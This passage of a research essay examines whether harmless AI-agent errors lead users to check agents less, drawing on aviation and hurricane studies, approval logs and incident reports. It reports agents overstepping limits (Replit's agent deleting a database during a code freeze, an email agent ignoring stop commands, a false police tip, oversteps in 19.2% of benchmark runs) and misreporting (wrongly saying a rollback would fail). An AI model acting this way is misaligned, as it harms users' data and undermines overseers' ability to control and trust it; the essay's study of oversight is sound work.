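Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after accidents and near misses. Their method was fixed-effects Poisson regression. Poisson regression suits counts of rare events, and in simplified form the model is:

log(expected accidents) = the airline's own baseline + b × earlier near misses + other factors

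If b were −0.02, for example, each additional near miss would be associated with about 2% fewer accidents later. Because of the separate baselines, called "fixed effects", the model compares an airline with its own record at other times rather than with a rival that has older planes or more difficult routes.

Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines pay attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which have caused accidents before. They look less closely at events that have yet to cause one, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should be stopped.

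An airline that carried on as before after a near miss would also show no improvement, so the study is better evidence that airlines miss chances to learn than that near misses make them careless.

The difference between the two kinds of near miss fits Sandman's explanation of why people disagree about them. Airlines know that fires and ice can bring down planes, so they see another fire as the return of a known danger. If a certain kind of runway error has never ended in an accident, another harmless one can look like more evidence that such errors are safe, and for some of them that might be correct. Georgetown University quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident, which covers anything short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety. That probably includes errors that a dependable safeguard stopped, and an airline may have little to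 change after one of those.

Changes in reporting could also distort the results. An airline whose new managers take safety more seriously might report more near misses and have fewer accidents, and the near misses would then appear to have caused an improvement that the managers brought about. Giving each airline its own baseline doesn't solve this, because the change happens within one airline. But better reporting should affect both kinds of near miss, so it doesn't easily explain why improvement followed only one kind.

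In the Claims Journal article, Madsen says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If even airlines overlook the less dramatic ones, people who use agents probably do too. A user is likely to remember the time an agent nearly wiped a database, but not the time it opened a folder outside its project and did nothing there.

### A hurricane that missed Florida

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit Florida. The storm grew to Category 5, the strongest category, but turned away without making landfall there. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of threatened, flood-prone areas by phone over five days as the storm approached. They surveyed 255 of the same households again several months later.

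Worry about flooding at home fell from an average of 2.6 to 2.4 (p = 0.017). The estimated yearly chance of a flood, the expected cost of repairs and concern about the consequences also fell, but not significantly. Even the fall in worry is weak evidence, because a common correction for testing four measures at once would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The larger problem is that the first survey took place during the emergency. Residents had good reason to worry more as Dorian approached than months after it had passed, whether or not they learned anything from the near miss. To show a near-miss effect, de Wolf and colleagues would have needed to know how worried residents were before Dorian formed, or how worry changed in similar places that Dorian never threatened. The same problem affects their clearest result, a fall in risk aversion from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale (p < .001),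 which they attribute partly to people being more cautious in an emergency.

One in four residents didn't know that they lived in an area the storm could affect, so they may not have experienced it as a near miss.

The Dorian survey involved a real hurricane, unlike the hypothetical scenarios described earlier. But it had no comparison group, and its before-and-after results cover beliefs and attitudes rather than actions. These shifted in the same direction as in the scenario studies, but the survey doesn't show that residents would prepare less for the next storm.

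The Dorian study does offer some support for Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between felt risk and stated risk. Residents worried more when the storm was stronger, but their estimates of the yearly chance of a flood did not follow the wind speed. After the storm, worry fell while those estimates barely changed. Residents were probably right not to change them, because one storm's wind speed is weak evidence of how often a house floods over many years. The difference between worry and estimates therefore does not necessarily mean that people were ignoring their own estimates.

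People whose homes had flooded before were more likely than others to become less worried and less concerned after Dorian. But they also tended to be more worried in the first survey, so their worry had more room to drop.

### Approval and interruption in agent logs

Developers who use coding agents leave a much more detailed record, because the software can log each approval and interruption. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how both change as people gain experience with Claude Code.

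| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

(A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary rather than approving each step. Part of the rise in interruptions could be replacing refusals, since someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a step.

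Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000, they did so most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Public logs show a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Yet users of Claude Code interrupted it in only about 4.5% of turns, with no clear trend over time. They objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the code it wrote.

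So these developers handed over more of the writing but didn't interrupt less often. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because Baumann and colleagues tracked interruptions by date rather than by each user's experience. If experienced users interrupt more but new users keep arriving, the overall rate can stay level.

Users are also delegating larger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analyzed use of OpenAI's agent, Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The number of weekly users also grew more than fivefold, fastest among people who aren't software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which presumably leaves less attention for each. These figures don't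 show what users did after an error.

By the summer, many users of Claude Code were barely checking individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were still paying some attention. Approving nearly every permission request could also be sensible if nearly all of them are safe.

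Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more previous requests.

This experiment suggests that people can stop checking even without a near miss. The earlier requests were ordinary, and approving the command did no damage. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what a person wants. But the testers in the experiment weren't risking their own files, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new default called auto mode, in which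 a program checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Why the totals can't isolate harmless errors

Harmless errors are only one of several reasons automatic approval could become more common, and each reason should produce a different pattern in individual users' records.

| Possible cause | What users' logs would show |
|---|---|
| A run of successes | Automatic approval rises gradually over many clean tasks |
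| A better model | It rises for most users soon after a release |
| Harmless errors | After such an error, it rises more than among similar users who saw none |
| Cautious users leaving | Nobody changes, but the people who remain approve more |
| Fatigue | It rises with the number of requests, whatever their results |
| A new default setting | It jumps on the day of the change |

All six would raise the total. Cautious users leaving could have a large effect. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run without approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit, the share who always let it run rises from 20% to 40% (20 of 50), even though none of the remaining users changed their behavior. The share in Anthropic's figures also roughly doubled.

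Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These most experienced users are unusual, and they might have been more willing to delegate from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some may simply have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

Better models probably account for part of the trend. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Relying more on an agent that works better is reasonable. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic thinks this suggests other factors were also involved,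 such as growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

Comparing totals from before and after the summer of 2026 would be especially misleading. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on August 14, so automatic approval would have risen even if users' attitudes had not changed.

### How a log study could answer the question

A log study would have to identify individual errors and then follow the same users through their later tasks. As of December 2026, no developer or research group appears to have published such a study comparing harmless errors with harmful ones.

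Each error would need labels for the damage it did, the damage it could have done, and why it did no more: luck, a person, a safeguard, a reversal or nothing being at risk. Anthropic has tried something similar with sessions its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which helps separate an agent's errors from users' bad instructions.

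Researchers would need separate scores for actual and likely damage to distinguish a near miss from the deletion of temporary files. Deleting the folder that was restored from an hour-old backup would score close to 0 for actual damage, but it could score much higher for the damage that was likely without the backup.

Researchers would also need to know whether the user noticed the error. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue by itself, so the user may never learn of the error. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if it can't make progress. A researcher who overlooked this rule could mistake this switch for a user becoming more careful.

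After each error, the study should follow the user for perhaps 50 tasks, because the reactions in the disaster game and the driving simulator faded quickly. It should record what the user delegates (the size of tasks and the agent's permissions) and how much the user checks (refusals, interruptions and reviews of the agent's work). Users who quit should stay in the data and count as delegating nothing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy approve actions more carefully.

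Accidents of timing could serve as a natural experiment. Suppose many users' systems back up their files once a day. If an agent deletes a folder just after a backup, the user loses almost nothing, but the same deletion just before the next backup could destroy a day's work. Among users with the same backup schedule, the difference is largely luck, so comparing their later behavior would give a good estimate of outcome bias.

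Measuring the near-miss effect is harder because it requires a comparison with users who saw no error, and people who give agents difficult jobs see more errors. Researchers could compare users who gave the same model nearly identical tasks but got different results, since agents can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. They would still have to estimate how much of any change in behavior was a reasonable response to the error before calling the rest a bias.

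Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose one session in 100 contains an error that the user notices, and one in 20 of those errors does lasting damage. As calculated earlier, detecting a difference between 40% and 50% requires 385 users in each group. Finding 385 users who suffered a harmful error would take about 770,000 sessions. Baumann and colleagues collected 18,000 sessions, which at those rates would contain about 171 harmless errors and only nine harmful ones.

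Their logs have labels for prompts in which a user rejects or undoes the agent's work, which could help researchers find errors that users reversed. But if a user throws away everything the agent did, the session never enters the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each would have scored zero for success, the average score would fall from 73.2 out of 100 to 58.6.

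Developers have far more data, but their published samples don't necessarily follow the same people for long. A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time, so it could follow fewer people for longer. It can't reliably do this for agents that customers build with its models, because it sees each request separately and often can't tell which requests belong to the same session.

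## Reported cases of agent errors that were caught or undone

Nobody has yet run a log study of this kind, so reports of individual incidents are the main record of what people do after a real agent makes a mistake. News reports and users' own posts also include details that logs leave out, such as what the user expected and whom they blamed. The table sorts five cases from 2025 and 2026 by what limited the harm.

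| What the agent did | What limited the harm | Lasting damage | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted an unrelated storage bucket (July 2026) | Luck: the bucket held nothing important | Nothing of consequence | Yes |
| Deleted a company's database (July 2025) | Reversal: the user recovered the data although the agent had advised that a rollback would fail | None to the data | Partly |
| Sent a police website a false tip about a murder (July 2026) | A safeguard: the site's records marked the tip as spam | None known | Depends on how good the screening is |
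| Deleted emails from a user's inbox (February 2026) | A person: the user stopped the agent partway | Hundreds of emails, by one account | No |
| Ordered 72 unwanted eggs (November 2026) | Little was at stake | The price of the eggs | No |

### A storage bucket and a company database

The closest real match to the folder example is in *Two Escapes, One Problem*, a CTO Advisor newsletter post. The author gave an agent access to an Amazon Web Services cloud account so that it could set up and run some lab work. The agent did the work correctly, but while cleaning up afterwards it also deleted an unrelated storage bucket (a container for files).

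The author lost nothing of consequence and took the blame, having never limited what the agent's credentials allowed. With those credentials, the agent could presumably have deleted a more important bucket just as easily, which is why this counts as a near miss. (If everything else in the account was equally disposable, the error was never dangerous.)

The author treated the deletion as a warning, but not as a reason to delegate less, and was still building up a research lab around agents. In the post, the author compares agents to "brilliant interns" and argues that people must either set limits before an agent runs or supply the judgment themselves afterwards. The user in Mittal and colleagues' survey who threw away an agent's changes with Git similarly kept delegating, but under tighter conditions.

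In the same week, an agent told to reproduce a test took a shortcut, so the test ran but didn't do what the author had asked. The author considered this the more important of the two errors, although it deleted nothing. Some users evidently learn from undramatic errors, at least when they notice them.

The best-known case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the app's database of business contacts even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work (Fortune, 2025), but he got the data back.

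Reports differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune describes a manual recovery by Lemkin, while the software blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin "luckily" ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback. If Vanlightly is right, the case is only partly a near miss. The rollback feature was a proper way to reverse the error, and The Stack quotes a description of it that covers database changes. But a user who believed the agent might never have tried it, so the recovery was lucky in that Lemkin decided to check.

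Descriptions of this event varied widely. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable". Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use a tool in production if it ignored orders and deleted the database. When Lemkin prompted the agent to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware, and wrote that it had destroyed months of work. By contrast, a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* called the episode "not a catastrophic software failure" and noted that Replit recovered the data.

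These resemble the vulnerable and resilient framings of a near miss. Some of the alarm may date from when Lemkin still thought the data was gone, so it may have been a reaction to an apparent loss rather than to a near miss. The agent's confession is weak evidence of the damage or its cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

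Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted it. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action and concludes that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

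Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic was describing the outcome and the police were judging the company's conduct. But the minimal impact is little evidence of how much harm the tip could have done. The site's screening was a dependable safeguard if it stops nearly every false tip, but if plausible ones usually get through, the police were lucky not to spend time on this one. In that case, the same mistake could have sent detectives after a false lead or raised a family's hopes.

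Despite the small impact, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Fortune reports that the company was also changing its training to make such behavior less likely. These changes can't be attributed to the false tip alone, because Anthropic disclosed it together with other cases, after publishing two reports that summer on cybersecurity incidents that it considered significantly more severe.

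### An inbox and a delivery of eggs

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting messages anyway. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it most likely lost the instruction to wait when it condensed a large inbox to fit its working memory. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it.

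Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The heading in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an agent that "reportedly tried" to delete emails, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* uses the phrase "virtual near-miss". The error was harmful, though it could have been worse, if the agent permanently deleted hundreds of emails, but it was reverted if Yue could restore them from a trash folder. The distinction matters for research on delegation because a user who has lost hundreds of emails has direct evidence that the agent's errors do harm.

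Before the error, the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which gained Yue's trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. So Yue delegated more after repeated successes, not after harmless errors. The test inbox was much smaller than the real one, so those successes were weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed.

Yue later called the episode a "rookie mistake". As with the storage bucket, the user took at least part of the blame. This can be useful, because people can fix their own mistakes by setting tighter limits. But people who blame themselves for an agent's mistakes, as many in Blackbox's survey expected to, could see many errors without ever lowering their opinion of the agent.

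Another error did even less damage. In November 2026, an agent ordered 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list it had been given by Matt Smith, who works for an investment firm. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reproduces part of their conversation about the order. The agent first suggested that it had misread a line in a photo of the list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, the agent replied that it had added them for no reason.

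The agent also referred to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith had a chance to catch the error but completed the purchase without noticing four cartons of 18 eggs. The harm was small because groceries are cheap. The error was not a near miss, because it did cost some money and was unlikely to cost much more.

Smith said this was the first time an AI hallucination (something the AI made up) had a "real-world consequence" for him. That implies that earlier hallucinations had been harmless, and he was still using an agent to shop. This fits the idea that people disregard harmless errors, but it fits equally well with Smith having seen few errors and many good results.

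### Do small escapes add up?

Some writers worry more about how a long series of errors changes people's standards than about any single error. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group gradually accepts departures from its own safety rules because nothing bad has followed. She used it in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

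Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarize how this happened at NASA. Engineers repeatedly found erosion on the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and recorded it openly. NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The schedule had slipped several times, and opponents of a launch now had to show that it was unsafe, instead of supporters having to show that it was safe. On the night before the last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them.

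In Vaughan's account, the managers and engineers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. The earlier escapes had changed the organization's standard, so later decisions looked cautious even to the people making them. This makes normalization of deviance broader than the near-miss effect.

A record without accidents should lower the estimated risk, as the earlier calculations showed, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. NASA read too much into a short record. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of losing the shuttle, there would have been a 38% chance of no losses in those 24 flights. All of them had also launched in warmer weather, so they were an especially poor guide to the risk of Challenger's last launch.

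The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly let the output of language models trigger actions with real consequences, although the models do not reliably follow instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

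Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a webpage. A clean record is weaker evidence that an agent will be safe from attacks than that it will avoid ordinary mistakes. An agent that has rarely deleted the wrong file will probably continue to do so rarely if the work stays the same. But attackers choose when to attack, and they have more reason to try as agents gain access to more money and data.

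Willison asked whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused a headline-grabbing loss. His posts are a rare record of how one user's checking changed over time. In October 2025, Willison (2025) suspected that working well with coding agents meant learning when not to review every line closely, and found this "deeply uncomfortable". In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) explains that by May 2026 he was no longer reviewing every line, even for software that other people would rely on. He compared the agent to another team in a large company, whose code he would read only if something broke, but he felt guilty because an agent can't be held accountable as a team can.

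Willison saw "an element of the normalization of deviance" in this. He wrote that each time a model writes correct code without close supervision, he runs a greater risk of trusting it at the wrong moment. But he was reacting to correct code, so his posts are evidence that success leads people to check less, not that harmless errors do. The agents had also become more reliable, so checking them less was partly reasonable.

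In *Today's Bite Point*, the blogger rob137 (2026) defends the change more firmly. Running an agent without permission checks was once so contentious that many people who did it kept quiet. In rob137's view, "the calculus changes when the risky thing stops failing", and models had become dependable enough at single actions and small code changes. Some programmers had started reviewing a finished set of changes rather than every step. This is sensible if the later review still catches the errors that matter in time to undo them.

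In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a statement about a handful of reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. An investigation found that this most often happened when users had given the agent full access and were running it without the usual protections. The statement doesn't include these users' reasons for going without protection. They might have relaxed after months of good results, which would be normalization of deviance, or they might have chosen full access on their first day because the permission requests annoyed them, which would not.

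The term also applies only where there is a rule to depart from. Many software teams have a rule that someone reviews code before release, so the term fits Willison's case fairly well. No comparable rule covers how closely to watch an agent that buys groceries. Barkett and colleagues argue that new technologies make this problem worse because, without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

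Their paper is mainly about AI companies rather than users. They argue that each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, and that commercial pressure, poor communication inside companies and weak outside oversight add to the problem. They concede that their evidence falls short of proof. Changes in AI companies' safety policies, for example, could reflect either normalization or learning from experience. Their historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can use them to show how standards slip but not how often that leads to disaster.

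Barkett and colleagues propose tracking successive versions of a company's safety policies to tell whether the company is learning or letting its standards slip. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if its standards are slipping. The same approach would work for users, by checking whether someone loosens an agent's permissions after evidence that it has improved or when a deadline is near.

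### Incidents that lead to fixes

Companies can also tighten standards after an error, as Replit did. Within days of the database deletion, Masad announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases, which programmers use to try things out, from production databases, which hold live data. According to Fortune, Replit also improved its rollback system and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it touch live code. SFist (2025) reports that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund.

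Software teams have long kept development and production databases separate. The incident pushed Replit to adopt this safety practice, which is the opposite of normalization. Users who delegated more to Replit's agent after these changes could have had good reason to, because the same mistake should now do less damage.

But the company was responding to a public failure. A deleted company database is plainly dangerous, like the near misses after which airlines improved, and Lemkin's posts brought it to the chief executive's attention. By contrast, the person who lost an unimportant storage bucket blamed loose credentials, which gives developers no reason to change anything. Public incidents may lead to fixes while users gradually get used to smaller errors that nobody reports.

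### Which errors become news

Errors don't become news in proportion to how often they happen. Yue's post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026), and it surely helped that the person who lost control of the agent worked on AI safety. The story about the eggs was funny, which probably helped it get attention too. If an agent deletes a folder and the user restores it in a minute, there is little to write about. Sometimes even the people affected don't know an error has occurred. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them.

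A benchmark from October 2026 gives some idea of how many errors may go unreported. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon collected 44 cases from sources such as news reports, forums and social media, and turned them into 286 tasks for agents in a contained test environment. Each task gave the agent an opportunity to go beyond what the user had authorized, and agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it.

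Agents overstepped slightly more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). If everyday work resembles these tests at all, users must see many oversteps that do no visible damage. But the researchers chose situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. SmarterArticles points out that nobody has a full count of agents' errors in real use.

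Even a complete list of errors would not show how they affect delegation. If Lemkin had used Replit less after July 2025, the cause might have been the deletion, the wrong advice about the rollback or the bad publicity. Separating these causes would require comparing him with users who experienced only some of them, including someone whose agent made the same mistake but who never got the data back.

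Most accounts also appear too soon to record a lasting change. The storage-bucket post came out in the week of the error, and the reports on Replit came out within about a week. They record people's first reactions and intentions, which can fade quickly. One onlooker responded to Yue's story by promising to stick to "supervised use of AI for now", and nobody knows how long that lasted. The people who run incident databases could learn more by contacting users a month after they report an error and asking what they now let the agent do without approval.

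## Experiments on wording that turns a near miss into a warning

The conflicting descriptions of the database that Replit's agent deleted can't show whether wording changed how people used the agent afterwards, because people who were already alarmed probably chose more alarming words. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers write the descriptions and randomly assign them to readers.

Tinsley and colleagues (2012) tested how descriptions of a near miss affect decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise and drilling for oil. Some participants read a resilient description of an earlier near miss, some read a vulnerable one, in which disaster "almost happened", and others read about no near miss. People who read the resilient version underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. The vulnerable version countered this effect, and the pattern was similar for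 all three hazards.

### Does vulnerable wording reverse the effect or cancel it?

Tinsley and colleagues write in their abstract that the vulnerable interpretation encourages more mitigation (steps that reduce harm from a disaster, such as evacuating). Sandman's account of this research is less hopeful. He writes that people who hear the vulnerable version are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss, so the wording only avoids false reassurance.

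The two descriptions can both be true, because "more mitigation" does not specify the comparison group. Suppose 50% of people who are told nothing decide to evacuate, compared with 35% of those who read the resilient version. If 50% of those who read the vulnerable version decide to evacuate, the wording has cancelled the near-miss effect, and if 60% do, it has reversed the effect. In both cases, more people decide to evacuate after reading the vulnerable version than after reading the resilient one.

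In one experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, participants faced a hurricane threat. Those who had read about a near miss with no bad consequences (the resilient version) were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read the vulnerable version or been told nothing. Dillon and Tinsley do not describe the vulnerable group as more careful than the people told nothing, and they add that earlier research had similar results. In a later article for general readers, Dillon compares the vulnerable version only with the resilient one and writes that it "counteracts" the basic effect.

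The evidence favors Sandman's reading that vulnerable wording cancels the effect, but it doesn't rule out a small reversal. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, for example, would take about 1,560 people in each group, roughly four times as many as a ten-point difference requires.

For an AI agent, a warning that makes people only as cautious as those told nothing may not be enough. That is a reasonable target in the hurricane experiments, because people learn little about the next storm from a lucky escape. But a user who learns about the deleted folder has evidence that the agent deletes folders. As calculated earlier, this should raise the user's estimate of the risk from 0.80% to 1.33% per task, so a notice about the deletion should leave the user more cautious than before.

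But some of that extra caution may come just from learning of an error, as it seems to have done in some of the experiments with fallible machines.

### A difference in wording or in facts?

The vulnerable descriptions may also have worked partly because they contained different facts. Dillon and Tinsley describe theirs as including "salient negative information", while the resilient version described an escape without obvious signs of damage. Dillon also explains that the presence of harm makes people think of vulnerability.

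Suppose two homeowners' houses survived the last hurricane. One owner hears only that the house was untouched, while the other also hears that the storm flattened a garage across the street. The second owner has learned something about the storm's strength and has good reason to worry more about the next one. If only the second owner evacuates next time, the cause could be the added fact rather than the wording.

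If a warning changes users' behavior because of the extra fact it contains, error reports for agents should include whatever shows how close the harm came, such as the age of the backup, and their tone hardly matters. If the tone causes the change, two reports with identical facts could lead users to behave differently. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if both versions of a report give the same facts and differ solely in order, emphasis and word choice.

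### Optimism, and why the odds may not be enough

Dillon and Tinsley used a mediation analysis to trace the effect of the resilient version partly to greater optimism. This kind of analysis tests whether the near miss goes with higher optimism, whether higher optimism goes with fewer precautions, and whether the direct link between the near miss and precautions shrinks after controlling for optimism. It can't prove that optimism is the cause, because somebody who has already decided to stay at home might feel more optimistic as a result.

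If optimism is the cause, though, correcting people's figures might not help. Dillon and Tinsley measured people's general optimism rather than their expectations about one storm. A user who feels generally hopeful after an agent deletes a folder without harm might feel the same way about a job that involves sending email, although nobody has tested that.

Dillon and Tinsley's second experiment tested whether messages about a hazard's risk could offset the influence of a near miss. In the later article, Dillon suggests from this line of research as a whole that facts about costs and calculated risks may not be enough to make people act, and that the accompanying story can change how people react. People who have had a resilient near miss may also need to hear about the harm that was possible.

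Sandman would first give people the odds, then stress how lucky the escape was and play down how well anybody coped. The two approaches complement each other, since people can use the odds to judge how much to worry, and the account of the escape gives them a reason to do so. But stressing luck is honest only when luck prevented the harm.

### Getting people to see a near miss at all

These descriptions assume that somebody has recognized the event as a near miss. The people who rated project managers for Dillon and Tinsley barely distinguished a near miss from a success. Later work with NASA staff tested whether messages from an organization could make people notice the difference.

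*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which subtle cues about accountability, the importance of the project and the need to avoid risk led both MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. The cues changed what people were looking for, without having to describe the near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

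A person who has just been reminded to avoid risk might judge projects more critically, even ones that went well, without getting better at recognizing near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* comes closer to testing recognition. It used a database of reports of unexpected events on uncrewed NASA missions. Near misses were reported at higher rates where the organization had a stronger safety climate, meaning a shared sense that safety matters, and where more was at stake. The effect of each also depended on the other.

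Reporting rates are hard to interpret by themselves. A high-stakes mission might report more near misses because its staff are more alert or because its work is harder and produces more of them. The follow-up laboratory experiments help because researchers can give every participant the same events. These experiments confirmed that a safety climate and high stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

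A team that uses agents could apply the idea before anything goes wrong. For example, its manager might ask everyone to record each time an agent changes something outside its assigned folder, whether or not it causes harm, and explain that a client's files are on the same drive. The request makes people accountable for noticing, and the explanation reminds them of the stakes. This suggestion extrapolates from spacecraft projects, where staff have formal systems for reporting anomalies and colleagues who read the reports. A person using an agent at home has neither, so any prompt to notice a near miss would have to come from the software.

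An agent can't always be relied on to tell users about a near miss. Mittal and colleagues point out that an agent decides how to report its actions and results as well as how to do the job, and their list of failures includes agents that misrepresent what they did. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work. A separate program that records deletions and checks the age of the last backup would be a better source for a near-miss notice than the agent's own summary.

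### What apologies and explanations do

Most research on how an AI should respond to its own error is about apologies. Apologies are usually meant to repair trust, whereas a near-miss notice should sometimes lower it.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot. The chatbot had made one of three errors with a fictional user named Alice: it suggested nursing or teaching because she was a woman, cited an article that didn't exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as "I didn't account for the time zone difference". An empathic one mentioned the effect on Alice, such as "confusion and inconvenience". The same correction followed every version, so only the apology varied.

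People generally preferred explanations. They favored the empathic version after the biased career advice, and had no clear preference after the invented article.

Differences between the explanations may account for part of this. A forgotten time zone sounds like a single slip that the chatbot has now corrected. The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which gives Alice a reason to expect more invented articles. In the terms used for near misses, the time-zone explanation is closer to resilience and the other is closer to vulnerability. Ashktorab and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and people might have found the longer explanation less relevant.

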